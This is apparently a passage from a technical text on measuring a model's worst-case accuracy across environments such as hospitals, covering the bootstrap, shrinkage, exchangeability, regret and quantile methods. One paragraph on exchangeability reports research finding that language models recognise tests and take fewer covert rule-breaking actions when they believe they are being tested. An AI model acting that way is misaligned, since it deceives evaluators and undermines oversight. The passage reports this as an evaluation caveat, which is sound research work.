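The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by reusing the test data. The tester draws examples at random from each environment's test set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, and then recalculates the minimum accuracy. She repeats this perhaps a thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

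The bootstrap works well when one environment is clearly the worst. Hospital 5 would have model A's lowest score in almost every repetition, so the bootstrap would measure only the noise in that hospital's accuracy. With 200 scans, the interval would run from about 61 to 74 per cent.

The bootstrap fails when several environments are nearly tied, because it treats the measured accuracies as the true ones. In the example with ten environments of 100 examples each, all with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, sampling noise has already spread out the measured accuracies, and resampling adds more noise. The average bootstrap minimum is about 83.5 per cent, below both the typical measured minimum of 85.4 and the true minimum of 90. A nominal 95 per cent bootstrap interval would contain the true minimum in fewer than one test in fifty.

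### Borrowing strength across environments

Scores from other hospitals can help to show whether a low score is due to chance. Statisticians use this information by moving each environment's measured accuracy towards the overall mean $\bar{a}$, a method known as shrinkage or partial pooling:

$$\tilde{a}_e = w_e\,\hat{a}_e + (1 - w_e)\,\bar{a}, \qquad w_e = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_e^2}.$$

Here $s_e$ is the standard error in environment $e$, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies. The tester estimates $\tau$ by subtracting the expected noise from the observed variation. An environment with few examples has a large standard error, so its score moves further towards the mean.

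With 200 scans per hospital, model B's scores vary slightly less than we would expect from noise alone. The estimate of $\tau$ is therefore zero, and the estimated accuracy at every hospital is the overall figure of 87 per cent. Model A's scores vary far more than noise could explain, so its estimated accuracy at hospital 5 rises only from 68 to about 69.5 per cent.

Shrinkage can hide the failures that worst-case accuracy should reveal. Suppose true accuracies usually vary by about 5 points around a mean of 90, and the model scores 68 per cent on 25 scans from a small clinic. The formula raises the estimate to about 85. If the clinic has an unusual scanner and the model's true accuracy there is 68 per cent, the adjusted estimate is about 17 points too high. A more detailed statistical model could adjust the score using only clinics with similar equipment, but the tester would have to know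 which similarities matter. It is safer to report the raw score and the number of scans beside the adjusted estimate.

The lowest adjusted score tends to overestimate the true minimum, because shrinkage removes some of the real variation along with the noise. A tester can instead use the fitted model to generate many plausible sets of true accuracies, take the minimum of each set, and report the range of those minima. For model B, the range would reflect both the evidence that its accuracy is similar across hospitals and the possibility that 200 scans were too few to show a difference.

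## What does the worst tested environment say about untested ones?

In the best case, the tested environments and the next one are random draws from the same population. After $N$ tests, the probability that accuracy in the next environment will be lower than in any tested so far is then $1/(N+1)$, which is 20 per cent after four environments and 5 per cent after nineteen. This result doesn't limit how far the next score can fall, and it doesn't hold if the tested environments share a feature that later ones lack. Researchers have tried several ways to estimate the worst case beyond the tested environments, but each depends on an assumption about untested environments that the test data can't confirm.

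### The chance of a new low

Suppose a supplier fixes a model and then tests it at $N$ hospitals, where its accuracies are $a_1, \dots, a_N$. Let $a_{N+1}$ be its accuracy at the next hospital. The hospitals are exchangeable if putting these $N+1$ accuracies in a different order would not change how probable they are. Random draws from one population of hospitals meet this condition. If there are no ties, exactly one of the accuracies is the lowest, and each has the same chance of being it. Therefore

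$$P\Big(a_{N+1} < \min_{n \leq N} a_n\Big) = \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

The argument needs no assumption about how accuracy varies between hospitals. Ties can only reduce the chance of a strictly lower score.

For five tested hospitals, the chance that a sixth scores below their minimum is one in six, or about 17 per cent. This chance is the same for model A, whose minimum is 68 per cent, as for model B, whose minimum is 84, because it averages over all the sets of hospitals that the supplier might have drawn. Given the scores actually observed, a sixth hospital may be less likely to fall below A's isolated 68 than below B's 84, which is close to B's other scores, but exchangeability alone can't show this.

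A score below the tested minimum quickly becomes more likely as more hospitals install the model. If $M$ hospitals install it after tests at $N$ others, the lowest of all $N+M$ scores comes from a new hospital with probability $M/(N+M)$. With five tested hospitals and 45 new ones, this probability is 90 per cent. The lowest score among five hospitals is therefore a poor estimate of the lowest score across a country.

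The tested minimum is more useful as a limit on how many hospitals do worse. If the $N$ tested hospitals are drawn at random, the chance that more than a share $s$ of all hospitals fall below the tested minimum is at most $(1-s)^N$. After five tests, there is up to a 33 per cent chance that more than a fifth of hospitals do worse than the worst one tested. The supplier would have to test 29 hospitals to be 95 per cent sure that no more than a tenth do worse. Used this way, the minimum is a cautious estimate of a low quantile of accuracy across hospitals.

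The one-in-six chance also assumes that the supplier chose the model before seeing the scores. If she picks whichever of fifty models has the highest minimum score at the same five hospitals, the chance that it scores lower at the next hospital than at any of those five is more than one in six.

### Hospitals that happen to be available

Testers usually work with whichever hospitals agree to share their scans. Suppose a fifth of a country's hospitals are small clinics with old scanners, and a model always does worse at a clinic than at any large hospital. If a tester draws nineteen hospitals at random from the whole country, there is a 5 per cent chance that the model will do worse at the next random hospital than at any of the nineteen. If all nineteen are large hospitals, the model will do worse at the next one whenever it is a clinic, which happens 20 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent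 of the time when it is another large hospital. The overall chance is then $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.05$, or 24 per cent. Testing at more large hospitals can bring this down towards 20 per cent but never below it.

The hospitals can also be too similar. If all nineteen belong to one chain and use the same scanners, a buyer from another chain learns little more from them than from one hospital. Time causes a similar problem. For example, the land-use model's later images of Africa were not exchangeable with the earlier ones.

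Exchangeability can also fail because some language models can recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from ordinary use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, against 0.92 for people. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test. Their experiments indicated that this awareness caused part of the difference. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because they would all still differ from ordinary use in being tests.

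### A bias that every tested environment shares

Hwang and colleagues' coloured-digit example is an extreme case of unrepresentative environments. The colour model has a higher minimum accuracy than the shape model, 80 per cent against 75, because all three tested environments are biased in the same direction.

Ye and colleagues showed that the same reversal can occur with trained models. They took three versions of the coloured digits, held out each in turn and trained on the other two. ERM had higher accuracy than invariant risk minimization (IRM) on every held-out version, so its mean and minimum accuracy were both higher. But IRM had higher accuracy in the worst of all possible versions. They could calculate this worst case because they controlled the colours.

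They then varied the strength of the IRM penalty from 0 to 1,000, training on versions where colour agreed with the label 100 and 90 per cent of the time. A stronger penalty raised the true worst-case accuracy, but accuracy on a test version with 80 per cent agreement fell as the true worst case improved. With 70 per cent agreement, the relation was mixed. A tester using the 70 per cent version would probably have picked a penalty of 50, which produced models whose true worst-case accuracy was worse than random guessing.

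Ye and colleagues explain that the result depends on how far the test environment is from the one where the model does worst. In their example, someone has pictures of cows in grassland, woods and forest, but few in a desert. A model that responds to green backgrounds will do well in all three, perhaps better than one that responds to the cow. Holding out each place in turn won't expose the shortcut, because all three are green.

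### Measuring how differently a model treats its environments

Ye and colleagues proposed a second measurement to report beside test accuracy. They divide a network into the layers that compute features and a last layer, with parameters $\gamma$, that turns the features into a prediction. For each training environment $e$, they calculate how the best last layer would begin to change if that environment counted for slightly more in training. Statisticians call this an influence function:

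$$I_e = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\gamma R^e(f),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective with respect to $\gamma$. If a feature means the same thing in every environment, giving any one of them more weight should change the last layer in about the same way. The researchers' index is the logarithm of the largest variance of $I_e$ across environments in any direction:

$$V = \ln \big\lVert \operatorname{Cov}_e(I_e) \big\rVert_2.$$

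The index has no natural scale, so Ye and colleagues also compute a baseline by pooling the training data, splitting it at random into artificial environments and recalculating the index. If the real value is well above the baseline, the model relies on features whose link to the label varies between environments, and a developer would then look for a different training method. If the two values are close and test accuracy is high, they advise collecting more varied environments instead of changing the method.

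The index predicted true worst-case accuracy well on coloured digits. Among models that all had good test accuracy, the correlation was between −0.84 and −0.98, so models with a lower index tended to do better in the worst version.

The evidence from photographs is much weaker. It comes from VLCS, which combines four image collections. Models were trained on three of the collections, and the table shows their percentage accuracy on held-back images from those three, then on images from the fourth (out-of-distribution accuracy). Mixup trains models on blends of images.

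| | Mean over three known collections | Accuracy with the fourth included |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 84.2 | 63.9 |
| ERM | 83.3 | 62.8 |
| Group DRO | 80.7 | 60.2 |
| IRM | 45.1 | 31.3 |

The index was near its baseline for ERM and Mixup and above it for group DRO, so Ye and colleagues correctly predicted that group DRO would do worse. But ordinary test accuracy had already ranked all four methods correctly, and ERM lost 20 points of accuracy even though its index had suggested it was stable. ERM's lowest accuracy on the three known collections was 73.6 per cent, so the tested minimum also overestimated its accuracy on unseen data, by about 11 points.

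The method assumes that a feature whose link to the label is stable in the training environments is stable everywhere. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption, a developer can only collect more environments. In Arjovsky's linear example, the spurious link had a different strength in each training environment, so the index could detect it. If colour agreed with the label exactly 90 per cent of the time in every training environment, the index would treat colour as a stable feature.

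### Adding the gap to the worst error

Hwang and colleagues wanted a figure closer to the true worst case that a tester could calculate from a few environments. They define the target as the highest error, over every possible environment, of one model trained on all the available environments. The tester can't compute that, so she holds out each of the $N$ available environments in turn, trains on the rest and records the error $R_n$ on the one left out. The proposed measure adds part of the range of these errors to the highest:

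$$\max_n R_n + \frac{1}{N-2}\Big(\max_n R_n - \min_n R_n\Big).$$

This gives the worst environment a weight above 1 and the best one a negative weight, much as risk extrapolation does. If the errors of models A and B at the five hospitals came from such a procedure, A would score $32 + 29/3$, or about 41.7 per cent, and B would score $16 + 5/3$, or about 17.7 per cent.

On the three versions of coloured digits, the colour model's errors are 10, 15 and 20 per cent, so its score is $20 + 10 = 30$. The shape model's error is 25 per cent on each, so its score is 25. The measure selects the shape model because its score is lower, whereas minimum accuracy alone would select the colour model. But this result depends on using only three versions. If the tester adds two more with between 80 and 90 per cent agreement, the weight on the gap falls from 1 to one third. The colour model's score then falls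 to 23.3, so the measure selects it, even though the new versions have the same bias as the original three.

The weight shrinks because Hwang and colleagues assume that a larger sample of environments comes closer to covering the full range. Their two theorems both concern a fixed model whose error lies between $a$ and $b$ over a very large set of environments. The first assumes that errors are drawn independently and uniformly from $[a, b]$. The true worst error is then about $(N+1)/N$ times the worst tested error, with an uncertainty proportional to $(b-a)/N$.

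The second theorem assumes that the highest tested error is within $(b-a)/N$ of $b$, and the lowest within $(b-a)/N$ of $a$. The tested range is then at least $(N-2)/N$ of the full range, $b-a$. The gap between $b$ and the highest tested error is at most $1/N$ of the full range, and therefore at most $1/(N-2)$ of the tested range, which gives the formula. To apply it to held-out errors, which come from $N$ different models, the researchers also assume that training on one more environment lowers the worst-case error.

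The second assumption is a strong one, because it says that the tested environments already come close to the worst. Even if errors are uniform random draws, as in the first theorem, the formula gives too low a figure with probability

$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{N-1}\Big)^{N-1},$$

which is about 32 per cent for five environments and approaches 37 per cent for many. The measure is therefore better suited to ranking methods than to promising a buyer that no hospital will do worse.

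### How well the measure tracks the true worst case

Hwang and colleagues tested the rankings on five datasets whose full set of environments they could control. SR-CMNIST has 101 versions of the coloured digits, with the link between colour and label ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. C-Cats&Dogs uses coloured photographs of cats and dogs in the same way, and L-CIFAR10 adds coloured lines to photographs of ten kinds of object. The other two, PACS-corrupted and VLCS-corrupted, start from existing collections with four environments each. The researchers expanded each collection to 64 environments by applying 15 kinds of image damage, such as blur.

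They ran 14 training methods from DomainBed and compared each measure's ranking of the methods with the ranking by true worst-case error. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical. The first row is an average over 12 set-ups, and each of the last three rows is an average over six runs.

| Dataset | Mean error | Worst error | Worst plus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-CMNIST | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
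| C-Cats&Dogs | −0.55 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| L-CIFAR10 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| PACS-corrupted | 0.69 | – | 0.74 |
| VLCS-corrupted | 0.59 | – | 0.67 |
| PACS-corrupted, one style of picture untested | 0.37 | – | 0.48 |

Selecting by mean error worked worst on the artificial colour shortcuts. On C-Cats&Dogs, methods with a lower mean error tended to have a higher true worst-case error. The method chosen by mean error there had a worst-case error 39.3 percentage points above the best method's, compared with 10.1 points for the method chosen by worst error plus gap. Most of the improvement over the mean came from using the worst error. Adding the gap helped on two of the three datasets where the researchers tried the worst error alone, and slightly hurt on the third.

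On the damaged photographs, which are closer to ordinary benchmarks, the mean was nearly as good as worst plus gap. Both did much worse when the tested environments left out one of the four picture styles. That case also had fewer tested environments, which may explain part of the drop.

In the colour experiments above, at least one tested environment had a reversed or missing colour clue. Other experiments used sets of five environments that all had the same bias. With these sets, worst plus gap had a rank correlation of 0.81 on L-CIFAR10 but only 0.25 on C-Cats&Dogs, where the standard deviation between runs was 0.40.

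Group DRO had the lowest true worst-case error in 11 of the 12 set-ups on SR-CMNIST, although it had not beaten ERM in the DomainBed study. This is probably because each set-up included environments with the colour clue reversed. Colour is then useless for prediction in some mixture of the training environments, so training for the worst mixture can produce a model that doesn't rely on it.

### Subpopulations of a given size

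A tester with data from only one hospital can still look for groups of patients on whom the model performs poorly, and ask how it would perform at a hospital with more of them. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) presents a method for estimating the model's average loss in the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population. The tester chooses $\alpha$ and the set of attributes $Z$, such as age, race and diagnosis, used to define subpopulations.

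Let $\mu(z)$ be the expected loss for patients with attributes $z$. The worst subpopulation consists of the patients with the highest values of $\mu$, and its average loss is

$$W_\alpha = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu(Z) - \eta,\, 0)\big] \right\}.$$

The formula is the conditional value at risk of $\mu(Z)$, and the best $\eta$ is a cutoff that $\mu(Z)$ exceeds for a share $\alpha$ of patients. Earlier, the worst fifth could include misclassified patients regardless of their attributes, so its accuracy depended only on the model's average error. Here the analyst can select patients only by their attributes, so a model that makes its errors in one recognisable group scores worse than one that spreads them out.

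If the only attribute is which of the five hospitals a patient attends, and the hospitals are the same size, the worst fifth is hospital 5, with an error rate of 32 per cent for model A and 16 for B. The worst two fifths also include hospital 4, and the rates are 19 per cent for A and 15 for B. For the worst four fifths, A has the lower rate, at about 11.8 per cent against 13.5. The tester can also set an acceptable loss and find the smallest share of patients for which a model meets it. With a limit of 20 per cent, A passes for every subpopulation that contains at least 37 per cent of the patients, while B passes for subpopulations of any size.

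With many attributes, hardly any two patients are alike, so the tester can't simply average the losses in each group. Li and colleagues estimate $W_\alpha$ as follows:

1. Divide the test data into several parts and set one aside.
2. On the other parts, fit a model that predicts the loss from the attributes, and find the cutoff.
3. On the part set aside, calculate $W_\alpha$ from the predicted losses.
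4. Compare actual with predicted losses for the patients above the cutoff, and add the average difference, counting only that group.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

The fourth step corrects for errors in the predicted losses. Li and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ patients, and that the tester can calculate an ordinary confidence interval. These results require that the patients were sampled independently and were not used to train the model under test. They also require that the predicted losses approach the true ones faster than $n^{-1/3}$, and that expected losses vary smoothly around the cutoff.

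They tried the method on the land-use images from WILDS, comparing four networks on 11,483 images from the training years. The attributes included place, date and cloud cover. One network, a version of CLIP, had learned from 400 million captioned images before its training on this task. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except in one column, which gives average losses.

| Network | Accuracy, training years | Loss, training years | Accuracy, later years | Accuracy in Africa, later years |
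|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61 | 2.78 | 56 | 38 |
| DenseNet, trained by ERM | 61 | 2.78 | 53 | 33 |
| DenseNet, trained by IRM | 59 | 2.44 | 51 | 31 |
| DPN-68 | 61 | 2.75 | 53 | 31 |

The four networks had nearly the same average accuracy, and the one trained by IRM had the lowest average loss. But CLIP had a much lower loss on the worst subpopulations, and its advantage grew as those subpopulations became smaller. CLIP was then the most accurate network on later images, both overall and in Africa.

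This result is useful to a tester who has no later images, but it is only one comparison. Li and colleagues included CLIP because earlier work had found it unusually robust. The method ranked the networks but did not predict their accuracy in Africa, where even CLIP was right on only 38 per cent of later images.

The tester also has to choose $\alpha$. For a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, Li and colleagues suggest 5 per cent, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. At that size, the loss in the worst subpopulation was up to six times the average.

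### Changing one practice and holding the patients fixed

The worst subpopulation may differ from the full population in ways that don't interest the tester. Suppose a sepsis model relies on a blood test that some hospitals order for almost everyone and others order rarely. A tester wants to know how well the model would perform on the same patients under a different ordering policy, but a search for the worst subpopulation over all attributes might pick out the oldest patients.

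Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, address this by dividing the variables into three sets. The distribution of the fixed variables $Z$ must stay the same. The distribution of the changeable variables $W$ may shift among patients with the same $Z$. Everything else must keep its present relation to both. With $h(W,Z)$ for the probability of including a patient, the worst-case risk for a share $\alpha$ is

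$$\sup_h \; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[h(W,Z) \mid Z] = \alpha.$$

The constraint selects the same share of patients at every value of $Z$. If age is a fixed variable, the selected patients have the same age distribution as the full population. The estimator follows nearly the same steps as Li and colleagues' estimator, except that the cutoff depends on $Z$. Its proof needs similar conditions on how quickly the predicted losses and cutoffs improve with more data.

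Subbaswamy and colleagues used data from one hospital to estimate how accurate a sepsis model would be at another. They trained the model on emergency-department records from the first hospital and evaluated it on 10,000 other patients there, holding demographics and disease status fixed while letting the ordering of a laboratory test vary. The first hospital ordered the test for 11 per cent of patients, while the second, which had similar patients, ordered it for 23 per cent. The worst 39 per cent of patients in the first hospital's data also had an ordering rate of 23 per cent, so the researchers used the model's accuracy on that subsample as their estimate for the second hospital. The model's actual accuracy there was lower than at the first hospital and close to the estimate, well inside its 95 per cent confidence interval.

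The model did worst on subsamples in which ordering the test was only weakly related to having sepsis, so it is likely to be less accurate at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. However, doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly.

The check used one pair of hospitals from the same health network, and the researchers chose the subsample size using the second hospital's ordering rate. A tester with no data from the second hospital would have had to guess that rate. Sepsis affected only 2.1 per cent of patients at the first hospital, so the number of missed cases could change a lot while accuracy changed only slightly.

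Li and colleagues argue that the proof behind this estimator contains errors and that, contrary to what Subbaswamy and colleagues claim, the estimator does not appear to remove the effect of mistakes in the predicted losses and cutoffs. If Li and colleagues are right, the confidence intervals may be too narrow. A slight error in the cutoff may still have little practical effect, because the true cutoff minimises the quantity being estimated, and that quantity changes very little near its minimum.

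Both methods need a lot of data to study small groups. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that the variance of their estimate grows in proportion to $1/\alpha^2$, so halving the share $\alpha$ roughly doubles the standard error. The model that predicts losses may also smooth out a rare group's very high loss, which makes the worst case look better than it is.

More importantly, neither method can create patients unlike those in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of intensive care units, where some events occur that never happen in an emergency department, so testers can't use emergency department records to learn how a model would do in intensive care. They can use these methods to find out what would happen if an existing group became more common, but not what would happen with a scanner that none of the tested hospitals owns.

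### Predicting accuracy from unlabelled scans

A new hospital can often supply scans long before anyone has labelled them, and some methods estimate a model's accuracy from such unlabelled data. One sets a confidence threshold so that, on familiar labelled data, the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new cases above the same threshold is then the estimate. Another method measures how often different models agree. A third uses optimal transport to compare the mix of labels the model predicts on the new data with the true mix in the familiar data.

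*ODP-Bench* compares ten methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy for these three.

| Test data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Label mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Land use in later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.80 |
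| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.96 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.92 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 |

The methods work well on artificial damage, which earlier studies had mostly used to test them. On the tumour slides, the models that agreed most with others tended to be less accurate. No method did well on all six rows, and a tester without labels can't know which one to trust at a new hospital.

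The researchers suggest that the methods fail on the worst groups because models are confident in their mistakes there. For example, a network that has learned to associate blond hair with women will confidently label a blond man as dark-haired. The strongly negative figures in the last column may have a simpler cause, which is that every bird in the worst Waterbirds group has the same label. A perfect model would give every bird that label, so its predictions would differ sharply from the mix of labels in the familiar data, and the method would give it the lowest accuracy estimate.

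Labelling a modest number of examples from the new environment avoids these problems. If an expert labels 200 randomly chosen scans from a hospital, the hospital can measure an accuracy near 90 per cent with a standard error of about 2 points, without assuming anything about its similarity to the hospitals already tested.

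## What does the minimum leave out, and what can be reported beside it?

Worst-case accuracy comes from a single environment. It doesn't show how hard that environment is, how well the model does in the others, or how much harm its errors cause. Measures such as regret and quantiles fill some of these gaps, but they depend on things the tester may not know. Regret depends on the best accuracy anyone could reach, and quantiles depend on how often each environment will occur. Publishing the score for every environment beside the minimum is most useful, because readers can then calculate many of the other measures themselves.

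### When one environment is hard for every model

Two more invented models, C and D, have the following percentage accuracies in five environments. The last row gives the best accuracy any model could reach in each.

| | Environments 1 to 4 (each) | Environment 5 | Mean | Minimum | Largest regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 95 | 66 | 89.2 | 66 | 4 |
| Model D | 80 | 68 | 77.6 | 68 | 16 |
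| Best attainable | 96 | 70 | | | |

D has the higher worst-case accuracy, although C is 15 points more accurate in four of the five environments. Environment 5 determines this ranking because it is hard for every model. Perhaps its scans are so blurred that even the best possible model would get 30 per cent of them wrong. Regret, the gap between a model's accuracy and the best attainable accuracy in the same environment, ranks C above D. C is never more than 4 points below the best attainable accuracy, while D is 16 points below it in four environments.

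One remedy, which Arjovsky describes, is to subtract a baseline $r_e$ from the risk in each environment before taking the maximum:

$$\max_{e} \big( R^e(f) - r_e \big).$$

The largest difference between an environment's risk and its baseline is the highest risk when every baseline is zero. If each baseline is the lowest risk attainable in that environment, the largest difference is the largest regret.

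Testers seldom know the best attainable accuracy, but they can put a lower limit on it by training another model on data from the hard environment. Koh and colleagues trained a second land-use model partly on later images, and its accuracy implies that the original model's regret in the worst region was at least 16 points. For the New York police stops, separate models did no better, which suggests that the regret was small. Regret may be small only because the records are poor, however, and the people in those groups still face just as many errors.

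### Comparing a model with a constant prediction

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, use a baseline that anyone can calculate. They study linear regression, where the relation between the inputs $X$ and the outcome $Y$ varies between environments. Their baseline is the error from always predicting the average outcome, which they set to zero. In environment $e$, a rule with coefficients $\beta$ improves on that baseline by its explained variance,

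$$V_e(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_e[Y^2] - \mathbb{E}_e[(Y - X\beta)^2].$$

Random noise in $Y$ adds the same amount to both terms and cancels, so an environment no longer looks worse just because it is noisy. Meinshausen and Bühlmann choose the $\beta$ that maximizes the lowest explained variance across environments.

In one of their examples, $Y$ depends on two independent inputs. The first input's coefficient is always 1, while the second's, $\eta$, varies between −4 and 6 across environments. Ordinary regression on the pooled data gives each input a weight of 1, because the average of $\eta$ is 1. This rule's explained variance is $2\eta$, so it does very well where $\eta$ is 6 but worse than a constant prediction wherever $\eta$ is negative. Minimising the highest squared error without a baseline gives the same rule, since 1 is also midway between −4 and 6. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's method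 gives the first input a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, and its explained variance is 1 in every environment.

The baseline also limits the influence of extreme environments. If $\eta$ were 20 in one rare environment, minimising the highest squared error would move the second weight from 1 to 8, midway between −4 and 20, but the explained-variance rule would not change. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that adding environments either leaves their rule unchanged or brings it closer to zero. If the rule reaches zero, no linear rule beats the constant prediction in every environment, and they treat this as a warning that ordinary regression may mislead.

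They also forecast the next minute's change in the euro-dollar exchange rate from the previous five minutes of prices for twelve financial contracts. Ordinary regression had more than half a million training examples for only 60 coefficients, but it predicted well mainly at the start of the training period and did much worse on later test data. For their method, they split the training period into three equal blocks and treated each as an environment. The method's accuracy was steadier over time and carried over to the test data.

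For a classifier, the equivalent constant prediction is the most common label. Measured relative to that baseline, the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model would be negative in all four health systems, which would be a sign that accuracy is the wrong measure for it.

A more demanding baseline isn't always better. Suppose a developer measures improvement over the pooled regression rule instead of a constant. Any other rule will do worse than the pooled rule in at least one environment, so the best guaranteed improvement is zero and the developer keeps the pooled rule. Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that the same happens when the baseline is any fixed rule whose coefficients are a weighted average of the environments' own.

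### Comparing a model with the best in each environment

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, train for the lowest worst-case regret. Their baseline is the lowest risk that any model in a permitted class $\mathcal{F}$ achieves in each environment:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \max_{e} \Big( R^e(f) - \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R^e(g) \Big).$$

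They prove by example that DRO can do badly on this measure. In one environment, every outcome is 0.1. In the other, a fair coin decides whether the outcome is 0 or 1, so the average is 0.5. The developer can predict either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error. In the second environment, the coin's randomness adds 0.25 to the average error of any prediction.

| Prediction | Error, constant outcome | Error, coin | Highest error | Largest regret |
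|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO picks 0.6 because that value has slightly lower error on the coin, where most of the error is unavoidable. Minimising regret picks 0.3, which is within 0.2 of both true averages.

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which DRO arguably chooses better. The example is restated below in terms of accuracy, with their small constant set to 1 point.

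| | Accuracy, environment 1 | Accuracy, environment 2 | Minimum | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Model F | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Model G | 49 | 60 | 49 | 51 |

Minimising regret selects F, because F is one point closer than G to E's perfect score in environment 1. But G is 50 points more accurate than F in environment 2, and most buyers would prefer it. The choice of F also depends on including E, a model that nobody would install. Without E, the best accuracy in environment 1 would be 50 per cent, G's largest regret would fall from 51 points to 1, and minimising regret would select G. A report that gives regret therefore has to name the models used for comparison.

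The model with the higher mean accuracy doesn't always have the smaller maximum regret. If we measure regret against the better of models A and B at each of the original five hospitals, A's largest regret is 16 points, at hospital 5, and B's is 8. B therefore does better on both maximum regret and worst-case accuracy.

A model with low regret can also be too inaccurate to use. Model C is within 4 points of the best attainable result in every environment, but it misreads a third of the scans in environment 5. If the standard is 80 per cent accuracy, neither C nor D should read those scans unaided.

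### Replacing the worst environment with a quantile

Another way to keep one environment from dominating is to leave the worst few out of account. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, assume that training and future environments are random draws from one population $Q$. They choose a share $\alpha$, such as 90 per cent, and look for the model with the lowest risk level $t$ that it stays within in at least that share of environments:

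$$\min_{f,\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{e \sim Q}\big(R^e(f) \leq t\big) \geq \alpha.$$

The $\alpha$-quantile of error is the worst case at $\alpha = 1$ and the median at $\alpha = 0.5$. If the five environments in the first table are equally likely and $\alpha = 0.8$, the quantile is 5 per cent for C and 20 per cent for D, so C ranks above D. Unlike CVaR, a quantile doesn't depend on how bad the results beyond it are.

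Their training algorithm calculates the model's risk in each training environment, fits a smooth curve to the distribution of those risks, and adjusts the model to lower the curve's $\alpha$-quantile. The curve extends past the highest training risk, so the algorithm allows for environments worse than any in the training set. How far it extends depends on the amount of smoothing, so choosing that amount means assuming how bad unseen environments might be.

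The most informative experiment used wildlife photographs from WILDS, with 243 cameras for training and 48 new ones for testing. The table gives the average loss per camera, where lower is better.

| Training method | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 2.35 | 5.45 |
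| Quantile, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training for the 90th percentile gave the lowest loss at the 90th percentile, and training for the 99th gave the lowest maximum. Group DRO, which trains for the worst known camera, had a higher maximum on new cameras than ERM did. The model trained with $\alpha = 0.75$ beats ERM on the mean, the median and the 90th percentile, but ranking by the maximum alone would place it below ERM. However, the maximum is the loss on only one of the 48 cameras, so small differences in it mean little.

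On a collection of molecules with 43,793 test environments, ERM had the lowest mean loss, 0.051, but its highest loss in any environment was 16.04. Quantile training at $\alpha = 0.99$ had a mean of 0.053 and a maximum of 7.16. The environments average fewer than four molecules each, so the maximum may reflect a single confident mistake. The published medians for IRM and group DRO are far too high for their means, so those figures can't be right, and ERM is the useful comparison.

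On Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses in the test environment, the method reached 71.4 per cent accuracy, close to the 72.1 per cent of a network trained on grey digits. Without an initial period of ERM training, it scored only 53.4 per cent. On five DomainBed collections it averaged 64.1 per cent, against 63.3 for ERM and 64.6 for the best method. Each collection has four or six environments, too few to compare quantiles.

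Eastwood and colleagues admit that environments are rarely independent draws from one population, since hospitals share funders and suppliers. They propose training a model on data from 100 randomly chosen American hospitals and then installing it nationally, where it should stay within the stated risk at about a fraction $\alpha$ of hospitals. That would answer the uncertainty argument for the minimum fairly well, but not the coverage argument, because 73 of the 731 hospitals that used the second version of Epic's sepsis model could get useless predictions without affecting a 90 per cent quantile.

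### Ties and levelling down

Two models can have the same minimum and differ in every other environment. A model that scored 66 per cent in all five environments would tie with model C, which scores 95 in four of them. Arjovsky notes this weakness and suggests looking for a model that has the best worst case and is also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other model is at least as accurate in every environment and more accurate in one. This rule breaks the tie in favour of C. It doesn't rank C against D, or A against B, because each model in those pairs is more accurate than the other in at least one environment.

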